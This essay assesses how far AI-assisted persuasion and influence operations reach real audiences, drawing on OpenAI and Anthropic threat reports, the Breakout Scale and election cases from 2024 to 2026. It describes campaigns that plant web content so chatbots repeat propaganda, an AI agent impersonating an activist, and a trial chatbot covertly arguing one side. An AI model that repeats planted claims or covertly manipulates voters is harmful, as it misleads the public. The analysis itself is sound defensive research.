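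In a consented trial of AI persuasion, Bluesky users might sign up for a feed after reading that it may contain AI-written political posts. The feed would insert those posts for a random half of the users and ordinary posts for the rest. The researchers would know which posts they delivered and could count replies, reposts and follows, so they could estimate several links in the chain using data from the same people. They would still need a survey to measure opinions, and people who volunteer for an experimental feed are unlikely to be typical voters.

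Condom-Tibau and colleagues also cite an experiment that used Reddit's awards to compare how much people imitate artificial agents and human peers. This is a field experiment on influence by machines, but imitating others' behavior is quite different from being persuaded by an argument.

### Buying an audience

Advertisers can pay for views rather than rely on people to share their messages. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated adverts. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their allies, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. At the $50 per thousand views that Chen and colleagues assumed, $187 million would buy 3.7 billion views.

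The adverts' targets included two Democrats, Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico. One video showed El-Sayed laughing at cards celebrating the September 11 attacks, and another showed Talarico defacing a Bible. Both candidates won, but their wins don't show what effect the adverts had. The adverts could have lowered each candidate's vote share by a point or two in a year when Democrats did well nearly everywhere, or they could have backfired. CNA cites findings by researchers and strategists that many of the adverts altered real footage or showed absurd scenes, which voters may have seen as manipulative.

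Estimates from earlier research differ too much to show how many people the adverts persuaded. At $100 per person persuaded, the adverts would have changed about 1.9 million minds. At $7, they would have changed 26 million, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues' figures come from opinions on tuition fees, which people change more easily than their party. If Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero applies to these adverts, they changed almost nobody's vote.

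To find out, a campaign could have shown the adverts in a random half of its target areas and compared the votes. But this would measure the effect of the advertising, not the effect of using AI. Without AI, a Republican group would probably have spent much of the money on conventional attack adverts, so isolating AI's contribution would require a third set of areas shown a conventional advert with the same message. AI may have mattered mainly by making adverts cheaper to produce, or by showing candidates doing things they never did.

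### Voters who ask a chatbot

A chatbot already has the attention of someone who opens it to ask about an election. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. No campaign had to pay to get his attention, and he told ChatGPT his political views himself.

Estimates of how common this is depend on what surveys ask. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to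 learn about candidates. Caucus AI has a stake in the subject because it works on what chatbots say about candidates.

British figures show the same spread. About one in eight voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. Local Government Lawyer reports that in a poll for the think tank Demos, 20% of UK adults had used a chatbot or AI search to find information about the May 2026 local and devolved elections. The poll surveyed 2,005 adults in the week before the vote, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. The two figures don't establish a trend, because only the later one includes AI search. In Scotland, the University of Strathclyde asked a narrower question and found that 7% had used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for, rising to 13%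 of those aged 16 to 24.

Even 7% of an electorate of 1 million is 70,000 people, all of them attentive. If the answers moved them 2 percentage points towards the same party just before the vote, that party would gain 1,400 supporters, over ten times as many as the comment on the drinks tax. But if the answers nudged left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, the net change could be zero, though people might end up more certain of their views. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may have this effect.

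There is no good estimate of how far chatbots lean to one side in ordinary use, or of what effect that has. Trials in which researchers tell a chatbot to argue for one side can't provide one, because ChatGPT and its rivals normally have no such instruction. In Kalla's eight-week trial, even a chatbot that deliberately and covertly argued for one side moved opinion by only about 1 point.

Outsiders can try to make a chatbot's answers favour one side. Some campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). This is called generative engine optimisation, and it would let a campaign reach people who think they are consulting a neutral source. The same article describes tests by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources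 when asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate.

Chatbots can also influence votes by recommending candidates. NPR asked five chatbots about races in New York, posing as voters with different politics. All five refused at first to say whom to vote for, but after two or three prompts all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated views. Such a list probably won't change a committed partisan's vote for governor. It could matter more in primaries and obscure local races, where voters know little about the candidates and, in a primary, can't choose by party. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for the less prominent races on their ballots.

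A chatbot can change what voters do without persuading them of anything. In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good found that 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead someone, such as a registration deadline later than the real one. Anthropic, whose Claude made many of the errors, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the testers used a programming interface. The testers replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results. But the UK AI Security Institute found little evidence that using chatbots left people less informed about politics.

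The people who consult chatbots may not be the ones a campaign most wants to reach. In the Caucus AI poll, 9% of voters undecided between the parties expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters.

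## Influence operations that drew little engagement

In most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported publicly, few real people reacted to the AI-written posts, and in some the only visible replies came from other accounts in the same operation. An influence operation has to find an audience for its fake accounts and fake news sites, whereas people who ask a chatbot how to vote are already paying attention to it.

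### How the Breakout Scale works

Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 when he was head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks. He is now principal investigator at OpenAI and has written or co-written some of the company's reports that use the scale.

Nimmo (2020) explained in *The Breakout Scale* that investigators can't measure an operation's effect on opinion while it is running, so researchers and journalists had relied on large totals instead. News outlets reported, for example, that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. That total left out the agency's accounts on other platforms and didn't show how often anyone had seen a post.

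Nimmo proposed recording how far a message travels instead. An operation can change minds only in communities its posts reach, and investigators can often see a message pass from one community to another. Nimmo calls the place where operators first post a message its insertion point. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the message to a new audience.

Suppose a soft-drinks company secretly runs accounts for fake residents who oppose the town's drinks tax. Its operation could fall into any of the six categories:

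| Category | What has to happen | In the drinks-tax example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | The fake residents post in a Facebook group for shopkeepers, and nobody repeats it elsewhere |
| Two | It spreads to new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | Shopkeepers share the posts in other Facebook groups, or the fake residents also post on X and TikTok and nobody picks it up |
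| Three | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | Real residents pass the posts around on Facebook, X and TikTok |
| Four | Traditional media carry it | The local newspaper prints a post as a resident's opinion |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | A well-known footballer shares it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The council drops the tax |

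Nimmo's examples of Category One include a Polish operation that produced 15,000 tweets within minutes in 2017 and died out a couple of hours later. Category Two included Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network of hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, whose posts got reactions only from other accounts in the network. Operations seldom stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads on several platforms tends to attract journalists, and their coverage moves the operation to Category Four. Category Six is rare and mostly involves leaks of hacked documents, such as the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole in 2016. The party's chair resigned after their release.

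An operation's category applies to one moment, so it can fall as well as rise. The Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was active almost entirely on Instagram, and Nimmo put it in Category Two.

An operation can reach a high category without changing anyone's mind. Hostile press coverage counts as a breakout because it still brings the message to new people. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston over an Islamic centre and invited protesters to bring guns. Nimmo put this in Category Six because investigators who had spotted the plan in advance would have had to treat it as an emergency. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt.

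### What a developer can see

AI developers have the operators' prompts, the model's replies and any documents the operators paste in, so they sometimes catch an operation while its operators are still planning it. After that, they depend mostly on public evidence. Their investigators search the web for posts that match the generated text, then record each account's follower count and whatever views, likes and shares the site displays. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company loses sight of an operation once it goes live and then relies on public research, press reports and data from other companies.

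Social media platforms hold much of the missing evidence. They know which users saw a post, and their private data can help them tell whether the people who posted it also run the accounts that liked it. Independent researchers don't have this data, but they can follow an operation across several platforms. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that such work sometimes showed an alarming claim to be less serious than it sounded. For example, a campaign with a reported 200,000 fake Chinese accounts might turn out to have had almost no audience.

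Developers can overestimate or underestimate an operation's audience. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a system for running about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The system's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but customers could choose how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million. Anthropic couldn't verify the dashboard's figures, and even accurate figures would not show that any Malaysian voters had seen the content.

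### Low ratings from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations and rated none of them above Category Two. Anthropic's first published case, in 2025, was a service that ran more than 100 fake personas for paying clients. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the service to an operator that OpenAI had banned in 2024, so the operator stayed in business after losing access to one company's model.

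The same OpenAI report covers an operation from China called "Nine—emdash Line", after China's disputed maritime boundary and the dashes in the AI-written posts. Its accounts criticised Vietnam's environmental record in the South China Sea, the president of the Philippines, and pro-democracy activists from Hong Kong. OpenAI put it in Category Two. Most posts got little or no engagement, and often only the operation's own accounts replied or reposted. In one exchange, one of the network's accounts attacked two Hong Kong activists and another defended them. All the reactions to the original post came from within the network.

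A larger operation also drew little public engagement. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's documents described a wider programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. When OpenAI's investigators searched for the campaign against Takaichi, they found YouTube videos with no more than four views and tweets that typically had no engagement. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

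OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) acknowledges that this evidence was probably incomplete. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the investigators may have seen only what remained. The posts they found also don't appear to have come from ChatGPT. The case is better evidence of how little a well-staffed operation can achieve than of how persuasive any particular model is.

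In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of accounts from China in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", posted cartoons and comments against American trade policy. It also appeared to belong to a wider network that spread false claims about a breach of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation* reports that the two campaigns received ratings of 1 and 2, which would put "Data Center Bandwagon" in Category Two. Nimmo told CyberScoop that the American debate about data centres already existed and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operation had shaped it.

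OpenAI has a stake in how these operations are rated. CyberScoop notes that the company wants to build data centres itself, and any developer would rather announce that people who misused its product achieved little. But the ratings depend largely on posts that outsiders can look up, and outsiders have sometimes reached similar conclusions. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the "Nine—emdash Line" network. OpenAI has also published ratings that reflect less well on it, including two in February 2026 for operations that reached Category Four by getting articles onto news sites.

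In August 2026, operators who were very probably in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one article, on migration policy, to a professor of food science.

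OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Its typical social media posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The rating seems to depend on a set of related Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. These channels covered politics in Germany, the United States and other countries, and only some mentioned the institute. One carried German posts written with ChatGPT. For most of the others, the only ChatGPT outputs OpenAI describes are logos and Russian summaries of the channels' posts. So ChatGPT wrote most of its text for parts of the operation with smaller audiences.

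### Nine cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they aren't a representative sample of what people try to do with Claude.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main audience | What it produced | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single operator in Kenya | Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets praising a minister and attacking the opposition | One |
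| An advertising agency in France | The United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, among others | 8,913 or more articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| A technology company in Turkey | Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers | Two |
| People aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Videos with AI-generated speakers, Instagram posts and private chats in a real activist's name | Two |
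| People working in or for three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iran and other countries | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in at least six languages | Three |
| A single operator in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, meant for video livestreams | Three |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | European politicians, UN bodies and social media users | About 300 fake influencer accounts, human rights reports and speeches for a UN session | Three |
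| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | The Central African Republic | Daily radio and news content | Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | News articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |

Anthropic concluded that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. The last two operations in the table, which had radio stations or state broadcasters to carry their material, reached the widest real audiences.

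The French network published a lot but drew little engagement. Its sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The operators had Claude rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that one or more of the operators' clients had a stake in that conflict, although only 318 of the network's articles, fewer than 4%, focused on Congo.

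The total is about 127 articles per site, far more than a small team could write by hand in that time. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement, and it found no sign that anyone outside the network had spread them. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an authentic audience, so the sites might have found readers eventually. The operators created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network probably had at least four months. That isn't long for a new publication, but it is long enough for thousands of articles to have attracted some readers if producing enough content were the main obstacle. However, the operators designed the articles to rank highly in search engines, and counts of likes and replies may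 miss people who found an article through a search and only read it.

Several of Anthropic's Category Three ratings look too high by Nimmo's definition, which requires a message to spread to new communities on more than one platform. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found matching videos on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. Unless independent people ran the channels, that fits Category Two better. Anthropic justified its rating of the operation linked to the Emirates by saying it ran across several platforms, but so do many Category Two operations. The Iranian case is less clear, because sympathetic channels carried the material but the operators paid for at least some of that distribution.

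The Iranian opposition case fits the scale badly for a different reason, which is that private conversations hardly register on a scale of public spread. The operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts didn't know that an AI was involved. Of the nine cases, this one comes closest to the long conversations that worked so well in online trials. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral and is less useful for others.

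### One batch of tweets on six accounts

When an operation fails, it is usually hard to tell whether its messages were poor or had no readers. A case OpenAI calls "Fish Food" helps to separate these explanations. It involved ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

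On one occasion this user produced seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The model, the instructions and the purpose were the same for all six, but their audiences were not:

| | Followers of the account | Views of the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed tweet | Over 600,000 | Over 150,000 |
| Least-viewed tweet | 827 | 57 |

OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that an AI had written the tweets. The view counts support this. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, whose tweet had 57 views. If views rose in exact proportion to followers, the larger account's tweet would have had about 41,000. It had more than three and a half times that, so followers explain most of the gap but not all of it. The rest could come from better wording or timing, X's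 recommendations, or shares by other large accounts.

This comparison shows that competent AI text isn't enough to attract readers to a small account. It can't show whether AI writing helped or hurt, because the batch contained no tweets written by people. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and whoever ran the accounts could have saved the best one for the largest audience. OpenAI also counted the followers in January 2026, which may have been some time after the tweets appeared.

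The most-viewed tweet had about as many views as the drinks-tax comment that persuaded 120 people in the earlier calculation, after allowing for inattention and forgetting. On the same assumptions, a tweet with 57 views would almost certainly persuade nobody, though it cost as much to write.

OpenAI placed "Fish Food" at the top end of Category Three because the content spread widely across social media but mainstream news outlets didn't cover it. The same user had also worked on sales pitches for influence campaigns in Africa, one with an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches.

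### Why "Stop News" fell from Category Three to Category Two

Investigators can also change a rating when they learn they misread the evidence. OpenAI first reported on "Stop News" in October 2024. The Russian operation, apparently the work of a marketing company, ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI rated it Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have entered "information partnerships" with it.

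VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the British sites to add their own material without the administrators' knowledge. In *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation to Category Two.

This discovery changed the significance of the articles on the British sites. If an editor had agreed to publish them, someone outside the operation would have carried its message to a new audience, which would have been a breakout. An article that the operators slip onto a site themselves is only another insertion point. Mistaking one for the other made the operation look more successful than it was, and OpenAI could not have discovered the mistake from the operators' use of ChatGPT alone.

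By 2025 the operators had become more ambitious. They used ChatGPT to write video scripts and prompts for other companies' video generators, and some of their videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI recorded the results as of that summer:

| Account | Followers | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Main X account for Africa | 172 | No post with more than four retweets |
| TikTok channel | About 1,900 | 56 videos with an average of 105 likes, and between 87 and 63,300 views each |
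| YouTube channel | About 1,900 | 50 videos with an average of 5,100 views, and between 126 and 37,000 views each |

The YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, and the most popular TikTok video had more views than most people's posts ever get. But OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the press had cited them, so it saw no breakout. It also could not tell how long viewers watched or whether they lived in the countries the videos were about.

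"Stop News" is in a lower category than the Burke Institute, even though the institute's typical posts got few views, because the scale ranks operations by whether a message moves between communities. A video can collect thousands of views from one community without anyone passing it on. Estimating how many people an operation persuaded would require the view counts as well as the category.

### China-linked accounts before the 2026 midterms

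CNA reports that Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts that were active on X before the American midterm elections of November 2026, and found that most of the attention they drew came from within their own circles. Graphika has no stake in the reputation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so its finding is a useful check on the developers' own ratings.

Graphika's research also covered Spamouflage, the network that Nimmo used as an example of Category Two in 2020. Its accounts were mostly reacting to one another then too, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Language models have since made it much easier to write fluent English in large quantities, but Spamouflage's biggest problem was that few people outside the network engaged with its posts.

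Other operations around the midterms were active but showed no clear sign of success. The threat intelligence firm Alethea reported that Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, had used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 bots and more than 150,000 posts on X. In early October it was targeting American, Israeli and French elections simultaneously. These totals, like the 8,913 articles on the French network's sites, measure the operators' effort rather than how many people read the material. A smaller campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented names from July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the elections.

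Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that an operation must first reach people, and that most small ones probably fail to do so. The record for these elections may still be incomplete. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that investigators may have stopped some operations quietly and may not discover others until much later, and that people who were targeted have reasons not to disclose it.

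## Influence operations that reached an audience

A few operations got their messages to people outside their own networks. Most did so through an audience someone else had built, such as a news site's readers or a radio station's listeners. All of them used AI, but the one with the highest rating used it mainly for paperwork.

### "Dark Clark" and the schools in Peru

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America called "Dark Clark". It is the first operation OpenAI has disrupted and placed in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, where a politician or celebrity takes up the message. Much of the operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation.

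The best-known episode began in Peru in May 2026. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* and Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describe the steps:

1. The operators emailed schools, posing as the education authority in Lima, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
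2. Some schools complied and sent back photographs, according to the operators.
3. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place, and the story reached the Polish press.
4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

None of the people who responded had to find AI-written propaganda convincing. The schools obeyed because the order seemed to come from a higher authority. Journalists covered an event that had apparently happened, and the politician reacted to a subject that already angers many Poles. A Polish article about the event could have been accurate about everything except who was behind it.

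The press coverage supports the claim that an event took place, but the claim that forged emails caused it depends more on the word of the operators, whom OpenAI caught taking credit for other people's work.

The operators used similar tricks elsewhere. According to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, they said they had used another forged address to get schools in Ecuador to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to the country's president and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. In Bolivia they circulated a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company warned of a state of emergency and possible water cuts. OpenAI matched some of these stories to press reports, fact-checks and official denials, and a denial is at least evidence that a story has spread.

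The operation takes its name from "Mia Clark", a fake persona the operators used to run the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America. The operators hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI calls the centre the most complex front identity it has disrupted. But the coverage in Peru and Poland came from the school events, not from the centre's research.

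Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the operators use ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and also to translate and edit. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it.

However, Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* adds that ChatGPT sometimes helped with forged documents, scripts for fake recordings, and text that matched the style of a particular country's institutions. This help may have mattered more than its small share of the work suggests, because a forged order to a Peruvian school has to read as if Peruvian officials wrote it, and a Russian office would otherwise need a very good translator. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT wrote the emails to the schools in Lima. Russia was forging documents long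 before it had language models, so the operators could probably have done this without ChatGPT.

The operators of "Dark Clark" may also have had local help. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, and claimed credit for activities that others had linked to it. According to Lautman, journalists who studied leaked documents found that Politology had recruited journalists and paid local media to publish stories. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation ran both Politology and "Dark Clark". If it did, "Dark Clark" may have paid for some of its press coverage.

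### "Bogus Bylines" and its invented journalists

OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", on the same day. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the articles were about the conflict between Iran and the United States. The operation appears to be the Iran-linked campaign active around the midterms.

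ChatGPT contributed more here than it did to "Dark Clark". Fakti.bg reports that the operators had it edit English drafts to meet particular outlets' requirements, then write emails offering the articles to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in KJZZ's report that AI helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

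The ability to write in bulk contributed little to the result. A hundred articles in about 15 months is six or seven a month, roughly one for each invented journalist, and a small team could have written that many by hand.

OpenAI put the articles in Category Four because real outlets carried them. Articles that an editor accepted are more significant, since they are breakouts rather than insertion points. Middle East Monitor, a site based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and is now reviewing how it handles submissions. The American site Daily Kos carried posts in its community section, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review, so those posts were insertion points.

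Nobody seems to have published how many people read the articles. Some outlets promoted them on their own social media accounts, so they may have reached those outlets' followers. But the articles often drew few comments or reactions, according to an NBC News report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments about the war in English and Persian. The comments typically got likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts, according to CNA. OpenAI put this part of the operation in Category Two.

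### Radio and state media

Two of the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report started with an existing audience. In one, the Category Four operation in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write for radio.

Radio reaches many people in the country who have no internet access, and regular listeners hear a bulletin regardless of who wrote it. The reach therefore came from radio, while Claude made it easier for one person to fill the airtime every day. The rating would mean less if the operator controlled the station, because the broadcasts would then be another insertion point, although the listeners would still be real.

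Networks of this kind may be starting to pay for AI subscriptions as an ordinary office expense. Lautman reports that in July 2026 investigators found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were in the name of someone who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic, but they don't establish a link to the radio operation.

The other case involved Russian state media. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that the staff and contractors who used Claude included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the local branch of a Russian state news service.

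Anthropic did not assign this case a category on the Breakout Scale, and it is hard to see which one would fit. The scale tracks how far a message spreads from where it was first placed, but a state broadcaster shows the message to its own viewers from the start. These desks would also have published propaganda without Claude. To find out what AI added, an outsider would need to know what they would have produced without it.

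### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet with invented reporters. Most of the researchers, including Linvill, work at Clemson.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state channel RT, and often replaced the outlet's name with its own. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published notes from the model. One of the first rewritten articles included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and used AI to score source articles for importance.

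Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the two periods.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier part of the earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
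| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The first row is a cautious estimate. The site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, so including those months would have made the increase look larger.

Entropy measures how mixed an article's subject matter is. A statistical model divides each article among 28 topics, and the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores 0. With natural logarithms, an article that is 92% about one topic and 8% about another scores about 0.28, while a split of 83% to 17% scores about 0.46. So the typical article became somewhat more mixed. Wack and colleagues describe the increase as almost a doubling, but it is about 55%.

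Average entropy is also an odd way to measure a website's breadth, because a site that published 28 articles, each about a different topic, would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence that DC Weekly broadened its range. When the operators copied articles word for word, they had to find ones that already had the right slant, and only a few partisan sites supplied them. With AI, they could take a mainstream story and add the slant.

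Another model produced the topic scores in the table by rating how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article in June and October. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the increases in guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine.

Wack and colleagues tested the articles' persuasiveness in an online trial with 880 American adults. They chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period and asked participants how much they agreed with the main claim of what they had read. Both sets of articles raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-assisted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the website equally credible in both periods.

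After adopting AI, the operators produced more than twice as many articles with no clear loss of persuasiveness. This is useful to a propagandist, especially since people wrote the earlier articles for partisan outlets and GPT-3 is far behind current models. But the trial used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest difference. The operators also changed their sources when they adopted AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the writing.

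The study by Wack and colleagues doesn't measure readership, so it can't show whether the extra articles brought more people to DC Weekly. The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories. Its best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media, which would be enough for Category Five. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

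### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in fake whistleblowers and had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz during the 2024 campaign.

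The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools about the accusation. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it.

Brandt attributes this to a data void, a period when people are asking about a new claim but reliable information about it doesn't yet exist. Until journalists and fact-checkers have had time to investigate and publish, a chatbot that draws on the web may find little except the claim itself. Search engines have had the same problem for years.

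Brandt argues that the chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and that they helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is plausible, but there is no good evidence for the second. NewsGuard asked the questions itself, and nobody has published a count of voters who asked them. Someone who asks whether Talarico faces such an accusation has probably already heard about the video. A false answer would confirm the claim for that person, which could be more damaging than a first exposure, but it wouldn't extend the video's reach.

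It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots, but other operations clearly are. Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* describes Portal Kombat, a Russian-backed network that put out more than 3.6 million stories in 2024 so that language models would repeat them. NewsGuard found that chatbots regularly passed its propaganda on to users. A website with hardly any human readers can now reach people through chatbots, so low traffic is weaker evidence of failure than it used to be.

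### The channel or the text

When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, Ben Nimmo told NPR that AI helps operators produce and translate content but does not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). On this view, the successful operations reached people because a trusted institution carried their messages, and the persuasiveness of the text mattered little. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI now says that the 30 operations it has exposed fit this pattern, because those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

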